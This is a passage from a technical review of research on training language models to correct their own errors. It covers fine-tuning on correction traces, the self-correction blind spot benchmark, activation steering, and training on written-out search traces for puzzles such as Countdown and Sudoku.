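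Pair-SFT's net gain is 13 points better than the untrained model's, but 12.2 of those points come from breaking fewer right answers and only 0.8 from fixing more wrong ones. The model fixed 27 problems and broke 18, a difference small enough to be chance. (SCoRe, the reinforcement learning method that Kumar and colleagues propose instead, gained 4.4 points on the same test.)

STaR fixed as many problems as Pair-SFT but broke 98 right answers. Its training set had no examples of leaving a right answer alone, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the basic Pair-SFT set had none either. Adding right-to-right traces to the STaR set cut the broken share to 2.2%, but it also halved the fixed share, to below its level before any training.

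The Pair-SFT model trained with right-to-right traces never turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong, a case of behavior collapse. It also had the highest final accuracy in the table, so a developer who chose by that measure would pick a model that doesn't correct its mistakes.

Even a lower broken share may not reflect better judgment. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) examined cases where net gain switched between positive and negative, and separated changes in the answers themselves from changes in whether a program could extract an answer from the text. Changes in extraction accounted for nearly the whole swing. Extraction can fail when, for example, a revision runs out of tokens or copies a placeholder instead of filling it in. Fine-tuning on complete, well-formatted second answers could prevent such failures, so fewer right answers would be counted as broken.

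### Small edits as evidence of collapse

Kumar and colleagues also measured how much of the text each model changed. They took the edit distance between the two answers, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, and divided it by the answers' combined length. If two 400-character answers differ by 20 substituted characters, the ratio is 20 / 800, or 0.025.

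Before fine-tuning, the model sometimes rewrote large parts of its answer. After fine-tuning with Pair-SFT or STaR, it mostly made small edits, and often none. Kumar and colleagues call this a form of behavior collapse, in which imitating revisions improves the first answer without teaching the model to revise. The Pair-SFT model's edits also differed somewhat between training problems and new ones, which suggests that what it learned about revising didn't generalize well.

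The ratio measures only how much text changed, and even a one-digit change can fix or introduce an arithmetic error. The basic STaR model was still revising, and its revisions changed whether a quarter of its answers were correct, mostly from right to wrong. The clearest evidence of collapse is therefore the row of zeros for Pair-SFT with right-to-right traces.

### Errors in the training data and errors of the trained model

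To test for distribution shift, Kumar and colleagues had the Pair-SFT model correct two sets of first attempts as training progressed. One was a fixed set the model had written before training, and the other was newly written by the model at that point in training. The model got better at correcting the fixed set, for both training problems and new ones, but worse at correcting its current attempts.

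Pair-SFT barely changed first-attempt accuracy on MATH, so better first answers can explain little of the decline. They could produce a similar decline elsewhere, because the remaining errors would be the hardest ones. Despite the decline, the Pair-SFT model in the table still fixed slightly more of its errors than the untrained model did.

The contrast is sharper for code. Pair-SFT raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing a fixed set of faulty programs, written by another model, from 47.3% to 59.8%. But on HumanEval, 164 programming problems where the model had to revise its own programs, net gain fell from +3.0 to −1.8 points and the fix rate fell from 17.1% (13 programs) to 9.8% (7 programs). These counts are small, and the tests also differ in that every program in the fixed set is faulty, so the model doesn't have to decide whether to revise.

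Fine-tuning on corrected answers can lower accuracy even when the training text contains no mistakes. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models revise their answers using feedback, then rewrite each successful revision as a solution that didn't refer to the earlier attempt. Fine-tuning on these solutions helped on code and science, but it lowered accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 84.1% to 76.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 89.1% to 81.3% for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The researchers suggest that the solutions still depended on the earlier attempt, which the model doesn't see at test time.

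One method has the model write an answer from the question alone, then trains it to move its prediction for each token towards what it would predict if it could also see the earlier attempt and feedback. First-attempt accuracy rose to 91.9% and 90.6%, so using revision during training leaves the model with less need to revise its answers.

### Collecting new attempts after each round

*Recursive Introspection* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RISE, a method that keeps the errors in the training data up to date by collecting new ones in each round. The current model attempts the training problems. When it fails, it receives a message that its answer is incorrect, with a request to try again. After one or more failures, a stronger model, GPT-3.5, reads the exchange and writes five answers, and the developer keeps the best. In a version without the stronger model, the model being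 trained writes 16 candidates itself.

Fine-tuning then gives each answer a weight that grows exponentially with its reward relative to the average for that problem, so failed attempts count for less but stay in the data. Before the next round, the developer retrains the original model on everything collected so far.

After two rounds, Llama 2 7B scored 37.3% on GSM8K at the first attempt and 55.0% by majority vote over five successive attempts. A majority vote over five independent answers from the same model scored 51.0%, so access to earlier attempts accounted for about 4 points of the 17.7-point gain. On MATH, both votes scored 10.4%. Mistral-7B gained more from access to its earlier attempts, scoring 59.2% against 50.6% for independent answers on GSM8K and 18.4% against 9.5% on MATH.

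The version without a teacher mostly improved first answers. One round of fine-tuning raised Llama-3-8B's first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K from 45.3% to 65.6%, while the gain from voting over five successive attempts grew only from 7.2 to 8.2 percentage points. Five independent answers reached 80.7% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for five successive ones. Qu and colleagues expected that this version would need more rounds than they were able to run.

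After every attempt, the test prompt labels the answer incorrect, even when it is right, which pressures the model to change right answers. After one round, the Llama 2 model changed 12.3% of its right answers to wrong ones at the first revision and 3.9% at the last. Adding traces in which one right answer follows a different right answer reduced these figures to 9.8% and 3.3%. In one example, the model apologises for a mistake it hasn't made and then repeats the same correct answer, so training had also taught it to use the language of correction when its answer was right.

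Qu and colleagues found that data built on the model's own attempts worked better than a teacher's answers alone. But a model's own errors weren't always the best ones to train on. Mistral-7B scored 62.7% after training on Llama 2's mistakes and 59.2% after training on its own, while Llama 2 scored 45.2% with Mistral's mistakes and 50.7% with its own. A weaker model's errors may be easier to learn from.

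*Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar loop for a model that operates graphical interfaces on real devices. A teacher scores each action and can take over after an error, and the system records the recovery. Later rounds collect more hard errors as the easy ones disappear.

### Resampling from the middle of a failed solution

RISE waits for a complete wrong answer, whereas a reasoning model may need to recover partway through its working. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, build traces for that case in four steps:

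1. Sample eight solutions to each of about 3,000 hard mathematics problems, and collect the ones with wrong final answers.
2. Cut each failed solution at half its length and discard the second half.
3. Sample five new continuations from the cut, and keep those that reach the right answer.
4. Fine-tune the model on the results, computing the loss only on the new continuation.

The main comparison is with rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains only on solutions that were correct from the start. Both training sets contained 6,000 solutions. On AIME 2025, a competition set, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 30.0% before training, 34.7% after training on correct solutions and 37.5% after training on recovery data. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 40.0%, 43.3% and 45.3%.

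Most of the improvement therefore came from fine-tuning on the model's successful reasoning, whether or not it included a recovery. The remaining 2.8 points for the smaller model may be partly due to the choice of problems. Recovery data comes only from problems the model failed at least once, while the comparison set can include problems it always solves.

Chen and colleagues argue that recovery data keeps improving accuracy at training set sizes where adding correct solutions no longer does. When they increased the set from 8,000 to 10,000 examples, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 35.3% to 30.0% with correct solutions only. But it also fell, from 40.0% to 33.3%, with recovery data from a single round of resampling. It rose to 43.3% only when they added data from a second round, which resampled the cases that had failed in the first. The advantage at that size may therefore come from harder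 or more varied examples rather than from recovery itself.

It is also unclear how many of the traces contain a recovery. Chen and colleagues describe the prefixes only as likely to contain errors, because a solution can go wrong after the cut. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the first error in failed solutions, and more than 60% of these errors came after the 50th step. Failed solutions therefore often begin with a long correct stretch, but because they can run to hundreds of steps, this doesn't show how many of the first errors would fall in the second half.

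Keeping only successful continuations makes the problem worse, because a model succeeds more often when the prefix contains no error. Suppose that half of the prefixes contain an error, and that a continuation succeeds 10% of the time after an error and 40% of the time otherwise. Then only one in five of the kept traces contains a mistake to recover from, and the rest teach the model to finish a solution that had no error so far.

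Yang and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by locating the error. The model compares its failed solution with a reference solution, finds its first wrong step and writes a replacement. They tested this on 334 problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. Continuing after the wrong step succeeded 0.071% of the time, resuming just before it 0.073%, and continuing from the replacement 1.56%. On problems this hard, resampling alone would yield almost no successful traces. But the replacement removes the error from the text, so fine-tuning on the corrected solution teaches the model to avoid the wrong step, not to recover after writing it.

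Chen and colleagues count phrases in their model's reasoning on AIME 2024 as evidence that it corrects itself. It wrote "I was wrong" 88 times, compared with 60 for the model trained on correct solutions, and "reconsider" 66 times, compared with 29. Cosmetic revisions would also raise these counts, so the share of mistakes the model fixes would be better evidence.

### Measuring recovery from a wrong start

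Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, also train on the beginnings of failed solutions, but they use reinforcement learning and measure recovery directly. They took problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters nearly always solved, found a rare failure on each, and cut it where the model still had about an even chance of reaching the right answer. A version that used less compute cut every failure at half its length. They then trained the model to continue from these prefixes, rewarding it for a correct final answer.

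The test used 131 problems that every model in the comparison sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Each model continued from the first part of one of its own wrong solutions and, separately, from the first part of a right one. The table shows accuracy when models were given the first 30% of the solution.

| Training | No prefix | Prefix of a wrong solution | Prefix of a right solution |
|---|---|---|---|
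| None | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| New problems of medium difficulty | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Failure prefixes, cut at even odds | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Failure prefixes, cut at half length | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

A wrong start lowered the untrained model's score by 12.0 points, but lowered the scores of the models trained on failure prefixes by only 6.5 and 3.3. The model trained on new problems lost 16.9 points, although it averaged 44.0% over five mathematics benchmarks, close to the main failure-prefix model's 44.5%. The benchmark averages alone would therefore not have shown the large difference in recovery.

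The models trained on failure prefixes also gained less from a correct start. A model that simply relied less on its earlier working would show both effects, but the benefit after wrong starts is larger than the loss after correct ones. Averaged over the two kinds of prefix, the untrained model's accuracy is 54.3%, while the two models trained on failure prefixes reach 56.2% and 57.4%. Kim and colleagues tested only one small model, and only on mathematics.

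Direct tests of fine-tuning have given less consistent results. Tsui reduced the self-correction blind spot by fine-tuning on correction traces. More than 98% of these traces were non-mathematical, yet the improvement extended to mathematics, which suggests that the traces brought out an ability the model already had. *First Try Matters* (2025), by contrast, found that including a larger share of corrective traces in the training data did not make models more likely to fix a wrong answer.

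In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on answers that begin off topic, admit the mistake and start again, with the off-topic part masked. They then pushed the model off topic by altering its internal activations while it wrote. The more correction examples the training set contained, the more often the model restarted its answer, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat.

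The interference continued during the restart, which may have limited how well any model could do. When a larger Llama model without this fine-tuning was given off-topic text and no interference, about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under interference. McKenzie and colleagues suggest repeating the fine-tuning with the interference switched on, so that the model is trained to correct itself under test conditions.

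## Why models leave errors they are able to fix

Training on correction traces could teach a model to fix errors it couldn't fix before, or get it to make corrections it was already able to make. Tsui's Self-Correction Bench tests for this unused ability by measuring the self-correction blind spot, the gap between how well a model fixes errors in a user's message and how well it fixes the same errors in its own reply.

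### The same error in two places

Special tokens in a chat model's input mark which text comes from the user and which from the model. Tsui puts an error in either the user's message or the model's reply, keeping the question and the wording of the error the same. The model starts a new reply if the error is in the user's message, and continues the existing reply if the error is in its own.

The benchmark has three sets of errors. The simplest consists of 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as that 1 + 1 is 3. For another 1,313 items, GPT-4.1 wrote an error into a solution to a GSM8K problem. The last 448 are solutions in which a language model had gone wrong by itself. Tsui then calculates

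blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

A blind spot of 0 means the position of the error makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from errors in its own reply.

Tsui, for example, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on correction traces. The model then reached the right answer on 36.3% of the GSM8K items when the error was in its own reply and on 55.6% when the error was in the user's message. Its blind spot fell from 1 − 0.019 / 0.652 = 0.971 before fine-tuning to 1 − 0.363 / 0.556 = 0.347 after. The blind spot also shrinks when a model gets worse at fixing the user's errors, as this one did, but that explains little of the change. If accuracy on the user's errors had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot would still have fallen to 0.443.

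Across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. On the trivial questions, Llama-4-Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, while Mistral-Small recovered from 4.2%. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of the same errors in its own reply, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why it left the rest uncorrected.

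The comparison changes more than the apparent author, though. A wrong answer to a trivial question is already a complete reply, so the model can stop there, whereas a user's message calls for a response. Tsui accepts that the design can't separate the role from the position in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when models rated the safety or correctness of actions. Models were more lenient when the action appeared in their own turn, but telling them in the prompt that they had written it had little effect. They were most lenient when they had produced the action themselves. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having models review their work in a fresh session for this reason, although it doesn't measure the blind spot.

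### Adding "Wait"

Tsui also added a single word after the error in the model's reply and let the model continue. The table shows average accuracy for the 14 models.

| Condition | Trivial questions | GSM8K errors | Errors from model-written solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in model's reply, nothing added | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| "However" added | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| "But" added | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
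| "Wait" added | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Error in user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without training. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B improved from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above the 84.3% it reached with reasoning on. The model could evidently fix most of these errors but needed a cue to start.

But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so "Wait" cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one. The word also works as a hint that the reasoning is wrong. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, when "Wait," led a model to reflect explicitly on faulty reasoning, its accuracy was about the same as when the prompt stated that the reasoning contained a mistake. In ordinary use, nobody knows which answers contain errors, so a developer would have to add "Wait" everywhere and accept that some right answers will become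 wrong, or add it only where the model seems uncertain.

### Corrections in the fine-tuning data

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples that developers use for fine-tuning. In five common datasets for models without reasoning training, including OpenAssistant and UltraFeedback, the median response contains no correction words, even counting "but" and "however". In two datasets of reasoning traces, the medians are 30 and 170. On the GSM8K items, the models themselves wrote nearly three times as many correction words after an error in the user's message as after one in their own reply.

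Kou and colleagues also trace the vocabulary to training data. Developers fine-tuned 14 models on reasoning traces, starting from base models that did not use "wait", and 13 of the 14 began using the word. The other model opened its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. In OLMo-3, the rate of "wait" rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand tokens during mid-training.

To test whether the data also affects repairs, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces of at most 1,024 tokens each, using low-rank adaptation and two passes through the data. This reduced the average blind spot by 76%. The rate at which the model recovered from errors in its own reply rose from 13.6% to 61.9% on the trivial questions, from 1.9% to 36.3% on GSM8K and from 2.0% to 23.2% on the model-written solutions. In two larger efforts, DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama models on 600,000 reasoning traces,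 which reduced the blind spot by 84.1% on average. Most of the benefit on this benchmark therefore needs only a small amount of data.

### Steering the model's sense of whose text it is

To look for the cause inside the model, Tsui compared its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, at the last token of the error. The average difference between the two positions gives a direction,

d = average of (activation with the error in the model's reply − activation with the error in the user's message).

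Subtracting a multiple of d while the model processes an error in its own reply pushes its internal state towards the one it has for a user's error. On the GSM8K items, this raised accuracy from 1.9% to 31.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 19.0% to 60.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Using a random direction of the same size gave 2.8% and 19.2%. Subtracting d closed 47% of the accuracy gap between errors in the model's reply and errors in the user's message for Llama, and 59% for Qwen. This is good evidence that the model's representation of conversational role affects whether it corrects an error.

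Tsui computed the direction from GSM8K errors, but it also worked for Llama on the other two sets. Llama's accuracy on the trivial questions rose to 48.6% as the direction was applied more strongly, then fell to 27.3% at the strongest setting. At that setting, the model sometimes wrote the marker that opens its own turn before correcting the error, as if the text so far had been a user's message.

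"Wait" seems to work differently from steering. It moved the activations by less than a tenth of one steering unit along the steering direction d, whereas steering took three to five units to work. Tsui concludes that correction has at least two nearly independent triggers. The measurement covers only one layer, so the two triggers could still converge later in the network.

### Errors the models made themselves

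The 64.5% average describes errors that someone else inserted, and Tsui cautions that it doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in use. The formula can't measure the blind spot for a model's own uncorrected errors, because accuracy in the model's reply is zero by definition and the result is always 1. The 4.3% to 10.8% given earlier is instead the share of their own uncorrected errors that three models fixed when the errors appeared in the user's message.

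The share of errors fixed varied with the model and the dataset. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fixed 9.9% of 274 of its own mathematical errors, compared with 65.2% of the inserted GSM8K errors. Some of the problems were very hard, but excluding the two most difficult sources raised the range for mathematics only to 10.5–12.5%.

Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the errors models could have fixed, since another prompt might bring out more repairs. The figures could also be too high, since some new attempts may have succeeded by luck. The experiment shows an unused skill for at most about one in ten of the models' own errors. For the rest, it doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill or needed a different prompt.

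A test with perfect error detection gave a similar result. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B to revise only their wrong answers. The 3B model fixed 2.5% of them, which raised its accuracy from 60% to 61%, and the 7B model fixed 3.3%, which raised its accuracy from 70% to 71%. Yet when each model answered every problem 12 times, at least one answer was right on 88% of the problems for the 3B model and 91% for the 7B model. The models could reach right answers to many problems they had failed, but they seldom did so when asked to revise.

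One possible reason is that a model's own errors are harder to fix than inserted ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, and suggests that stronger models make deeper errors, though a comparison of three models is weak evidence for this. Wu and colleagues found that even when a model fine-tuned on inserted errors caught its own mistake, it often repeated it. The kind of error also matters. In the snowballing experiments, ChatGPT and GPT-4 recognised most of their own mistakes, each of which was a short claim they could check separately.

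### Internal features and a proposed theory

Several studies have looked for signs of an error in a model's activations. Yuan and colleagues trained a probe on the activations to predict whether a solution was wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, it rated a random wrong solution as more likely to be wrong than a random right one 95% of the time. Given only the first step, it did so 79% of the time, compared with 59% for a classifier that read the text of that step. Part of the signal may reflect how hard the problem is. Among solutions to the same problem, wrong ones still scored higher on average, but for Qwen2.5-14B the difference was small.

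The signal was little help in repairing errors. Steering against the signal raised accuracy by at most four points, and choosing the solution with the lowest error score did worse than majority voting.

McKenzie and colleagues studied how Llama-3.3-70B recovers after being pushed off topic. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features, they found 26 features linked to whether a response fits its question. Switching these off reduced the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off random features did not reduce recoveries. The features contribute to restarts, but they need not form an internal error monitor. When given its off-topic text without any interference, the model restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, so reading the text was enough to trigger some restarts.

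Prompting affected restarts much as fine-tuning had. An instruction to get back on track when going off topic raised the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%, but about half of the restarts improved the answer with or without the instruction.

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the activations of the base model Llama-3.1-8B. Adding this direction to the activations of a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning traces made that version write "wait" and "hmm" more often, but adding it to the base model's activations did not have this effect. Fine-tuning had apparently connected an existing representation to a new behavior. The study covers one model and measures how often such words appear, not how often the model fixes its errors.

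Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical theory. They describe an error as a small disturbance to the model's internal state and use a number ρ, the spectral radius, for whether such disturbances grow or die out. In their account, a blind spot exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, and a word such as "Wait" triggers correction when its relative effect on the internal state, κ, exceeds

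(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

The theory doesn't yet explain the blind spot, partly because the two claims are inconsistent. When ρ is at least 1, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word with an effect would pass it. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold is vacuous in that range, and they explain Tsui's result for "Wait" using ρ = 0.95, where their theory predicts no blind spot. They also treat an error in the model's reply as a disturbance and an error in the user's message as text, whereas both are text in Tsui's benchmark.

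### Waking a skill and building one

Tsui's success with low-rank fine-tuning seems to conflict with the synthetic pretraining study, in which Ye and colleagues could not use this method to teach correction to a model pretrained on error-free solutions. One possible explanation is that a small change to the weights is enough to extend an existing skill but not to teach a new one. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could already fix 65.2% of the GSM8K errors when they came from a user, so fine-tuning only had to extend that skill to its own replies. Ye and colleagues' model had never seen a retraction and had to learn correction from scratch.

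Ye and colleagues' other results fit this reading. A rank-8 change to the embeddings was enough to read out the model's information about its errors, but only full fine-tuning clearly improved correction.

Other differences between the experiments could also explain the results. Llama is much larger than Ye and colleagues' model. Tsui measured recovery from inserted errors, whereas Ye and colleagues measured accuracy on whole problems, where the model has to deal with its own errors. Tsui's fine-tuned model might have improved much less on whole problems. A fairer comparison would be to pretrain a model on synthetic data that includes some retractions, train it on clean solutions until it stopped retracting, and then test whether low-rank fine-tuning restored the skill.

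## Training on written-out searches that include dead ends

A search trace records the whole run of a search algorithm, so it contains many failed attempts, whereas a correction trace usually contains one error and its repair. The algorithm tries a step and goes back to an earlier point if that step leads nowhere. Researchers write the run out as text and train a model to predict it, so that the model can search by generating text.

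### A Countdown example

In the puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. With four numbers, the first move has 24 options (six pairs and four operations), the second has 12 and the third has 4, so there are 1,152 possible paths. Depth-first search follows one path to its end, then returns to the latest point with an untried option. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the target 16 and the numbers 96, 11, 78 and 22.

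| Search trace | Clean solution |
|---|---|
| 96 − 78 = 18, leaving 11, 22, 18 | 96 − 78 = 18, leaving 11, 22, 18 |
| 22 − 11 = 11, leaving 18, 11 | |
| 18 − 11 = 7, not 16 | |
| Back to 18, 11: 18 + 11 = 29, not 16 | |
| Back to 11, 22, 18: 18 − 11 = 7, leaving 22, 7 | |
| 22 − 7 = 15, not 16 | |
| Back to 22, 7: 22 + 7 = 29, not 16 | |
| Back to 11, 22, 18: 22 / 11 = 2, leaving 18, 2 | 22 / 11 = 2, leaving 18, 2 |
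| 18 − 2 = 16, target reached | 18 − 2 = 16, target reached |

The clean solution is the search trace without the failed branches. The model backtracks by writing out an earlier state again, so the failed branches stay in its context.

Training on the full trace could teach a model to recognize a dead end, to return to an earlier state from which it can still reach the target, or only to write text that looks like a search. Recognizing a dead end is easy in this format because each branch continues until only one number is left, and the trace shows whether that number equals the target.

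### Stream of Search

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early test of this idea in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. They trained a model with 250 million parameters from scratch on Countdown alone, using 500,000 traces generated with 12 search strategies. Some strategies were depth-first, and others were breadth-first, extending several partial paths together. Simple rules guided the choice of branch, for example by comparing the sum of the remaining numbers with the target. Only 57% of the traces reached the target, and the rest recorded failed searches in full.

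A second model was trained for the same number of updates on clean solutions to all 500,000 problems. On new sets of numbers, it solved 25.7% of the problems, while the search model solved 51.3%. When the targets were also new, the search model solved 49.0%.

The search model also had many more chances to find the answer. A trace counted as correct if the right path appeared anywhere in it, and the solved traces visited 75 states on average, whereas a solution without dead ends has three steps. The result shows that a model can search in text, but it doesn't show that searching is the best way to use that much text.

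The search model then improved by training on its own output. Three rounds of STaR, which fine-tuned it on its successful traces, raised accuracy to 55.6%. A reinforcement learning method that rewarded correct and short traces raised accuracy to 56.5% and cut the average number of states visited in solved problems to 65. The improved models solved about 36% of a sample of training problems that the original searches had failed to solve, and about 4% of a sample that none of the 12 strategies could solve. The 4% result is better evidence of new ways of searching, since another of the 12 strategies might have solved many problems in the first sample.

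### Backtracking against independent samples

Qin and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same computation. For Countdown, they trained a backtracking model with 17 million parameters on 500,000 depth-first traces, of which 57% reached the target. They trained a direct model of the same size only on the clean solutions from the successful traces. At test time, the backtracking model wrote one trace of up to 4,096 tokens. The direct model drew many independent answers, and a problem counted as solved if any was right.

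Long traces are expensive because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. Qin and colleagues estimate the cost of writing T tokens as

layers × (a × T + d × T(T + 1) / 2),

where a is the cost per token of the fixed matrices in each layer and d is the width of the model. For the 17-million-parameter model, one trace of 4,096 tokens costs about as much as 23 separate answers of 256 tokens, although 16 such answers would contain the same number of tokens.

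On Countdown, the direct model outperformed the backtracking model at every budget. The backtracking model solved 102 of 200 test problems with its longest traces. But it did better than the direct model on hard Sudoku puzzles, where the main models had 38 million parameters.

The comparison depends on having a checker, and solutions to these puzzles are easy to check. When Qin and colleagues instead chose the direct model's most frequent Countdown solution, accuracy was about the same as with a single answer. Voting is poorly suited to Countdown because a puzzle can have several correct solutions, but the result shows that independent sampling requires some way to pick out a correct answer.

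The backtracking model's main weakness on Countdown was that it imitated the depth-first search that generated its training traces. The more wrong endings the search reached before the answer, the more the model tended to reach, while the direct model solved most problems within ten attempts. Larger backtracking models, up to 144 million parameters, did no better, since their training traces solved only 57% of the problems, but larger direct models kept improving. The traces may also have included too much detail. When Qin and colleagues removed the last step of each branch from the training text, the backtracking model solved 124 of the 200 problems and roughly matched the direct model.

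Qin and colleagues attribute the opposite result on Sudoku to search depth. A Countdown path has three steps, while a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 empty cells. When they tested this by joining two Countdown puzzles end to end, the direct model's lead shrank and sometimes reversed. Filling in ten more cells of each Sudoku shrank the backtracking model's lead at 38 million parameters, though the result at 17 million was unclear. The quality of the traces could also matter, because the Sudoku search solved 98% of its puzzles, which set a much higher ceiling for a model trained on its traces.

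Later training can make a model outperform its teacher. Reinforcement learning raised the Countdown backtracking model's score to nearly 70%. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) found that such training worked best when the starting traces had one backtrack for Countdown but five or ten for Sudoku.

### Why a dead end differs from a mistake

Every line of the Countdown trace above is true. Computing 22 − 11 = 11 was a legal move that didn't help. The algorithm then compared the result with the target and tried the next option, following a fixed procedure that determines both when to abandon a branch and what to try instead.

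Suppose the model had written 22 − 11 = 12. The procedure doesn't require it to check that line, and every later state would be based on the wrong number. To recover, the model would have to recheck a statement it had treated as true, find where the error began, and discard everything that followed from it. A false step can even hide a dead end, if the model writes 18 − 3 = 16 and reports success.

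The programs that generated the training traces for Stream of Search always calculated correctly, so the traces contained thousands of abandoned branches but no retracted miscalculations. The trained model made about 2.2 arithmetic errors per trace. Reinforcement learning reduced this to about 0.7, but because the figure counts errors made, the drop shows better arithmetic rather than better error correction. Better arithmetic may also explain some of the accuracy gained during that stage.

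### Recognizing a dead end

In *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) separated recognizing an error from returning to an earlier step. Their method, self-backtracking, trains a model on complete correct solutions and an equal number of examples that stop just after an error. Each example with an error contains the start of a correct solution, one wrong step and a special backtracking token, which resembles the BACK token that Ye and colleagues used in pretraining. In one example, the task is to make 62 from the numbers 2, 39, 45 and 10. The example starts with 45 − 39 = 6, continues with 39 + 6 = 45, and then gives the token because the 39 has already been used. As in other masked fine-tuning, the loss excludes the wrong step.

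Of the wrong steps, one fifth are unhelpful branches, two fifths contain false arithmetic, and two fifths use numbers that aren't available. Four fifths are therefore mistakes rather than dead ends, and the model learns the same token for both.

At test time, a program samples N continuations and sets aside those that contain the token. The basic method discards these and returns the remaining answer with the highest average probability under the model. The fuller method also takes √N of the flagged continuations, deletes the last step of each, and samples again from there. The table gives the Countdown results from the 2026 conference version, on new sets of numbers with familiar targets.

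| Training data and decoding | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions, most likely token each time | 28.6% | 34.0% |
| Correct solutions, beam search | 31.7% | 35.8% |
| Best of 8 answers, chosen by a reward model | 41.3% | 47.8% |
| Backtracking data, most likely token each time | 28.9% | 31.1% |
| Backtracking data, 32 samples, flagged ones discarded | 70.7% | 67.0% |
| Backtracking data, 32 samples, one return allowed | 73.5% | 68.8% |

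Most of the gain comes before the model backtracks. Yang and colleagues conclude that the token lets the model judge its current state, and the much lower score with a separate reward model supports this. A closer control would be to sample 32 answers from the model trained only on correct solutions and choose among them by the same probability. The beam search results suggest that this would not help much, since beam search also looks for probable answers.

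The judge detects some errors better than others. In the 2025 version's error analysis, wider sampling made failures to reach the target less common but incorrect arithmetic more common. The model changed the result of its last step to bring it closer to the target. These answers passed the filter, even though the training data contained many incorrect calculations followed by the token.

A model can also carry information about dead ends without using it well. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSearch*, trained a model with 3 million parameters on Countdown traces with six numbers and explicit returns. A program can label each state in a trace by whether the target is still reachable without going back. Simple probes could read this label from the model's activations, as well as whether the final answer would be right. The probes could read reachability before a branch ended,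 so the model represents more than the final comparison with the target. But pushing the activations along the directions the probes found did not consistently improve the model's reasoning.

### Returning to the right state

Allowing a return added 2.9 points for the smaller Llama model and 1.7 for the larger one. Further returns helped little because the new samples became less varied. The program always deletes one step rather than letting the model select where to return. This also removes the error from the context, so the experiment measures the value of a second try from the previous state.

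Yang and colleagues ran the same comparison on mazes, where the model had to find the shortest path. With eight samples, a return lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 93.1% on 20 × 20 mazes and barely changed it on 30 × 30 mazes, from 91.8% to 91.9%.

In Stream of Search, the model chooses which state to return to. It jumped to a nonexistent state only about eight times per thousand traces, which is good evidence that it can return to a valid state. But the target may be unreachable from that state, or another state may be a better choice. Scoring each return by whether the target was reachable from there would test the choice directly.

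One way to improve the choice is to put better returns into the training text. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) takes a model's Countdown trace and replaces one explored state with a state from a known solution. It then deletes everything after that point and lets the model continue, repeating the process if the model misses the next correct state. The result keeps some of the model's detours but includes the correct states. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the method scored 68.1% with 591 tokens per problem, against 55.5% with 3,160 tokens for Stream of Search.

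### Searches that turn into better first answers

The strongest self-backtracking model answers without backtracking. Yang and colleagues used sampling with returns to find correct Countdown solutions, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated this three times. Llama-3.2-1B then solved 79.6% of the problems in a single pass, using 34 tokens on average. The search had supplied better training data, from which the model learned to give solutions directly, so its first-attempt accuracy rose greatly without any recovery from mistakes.

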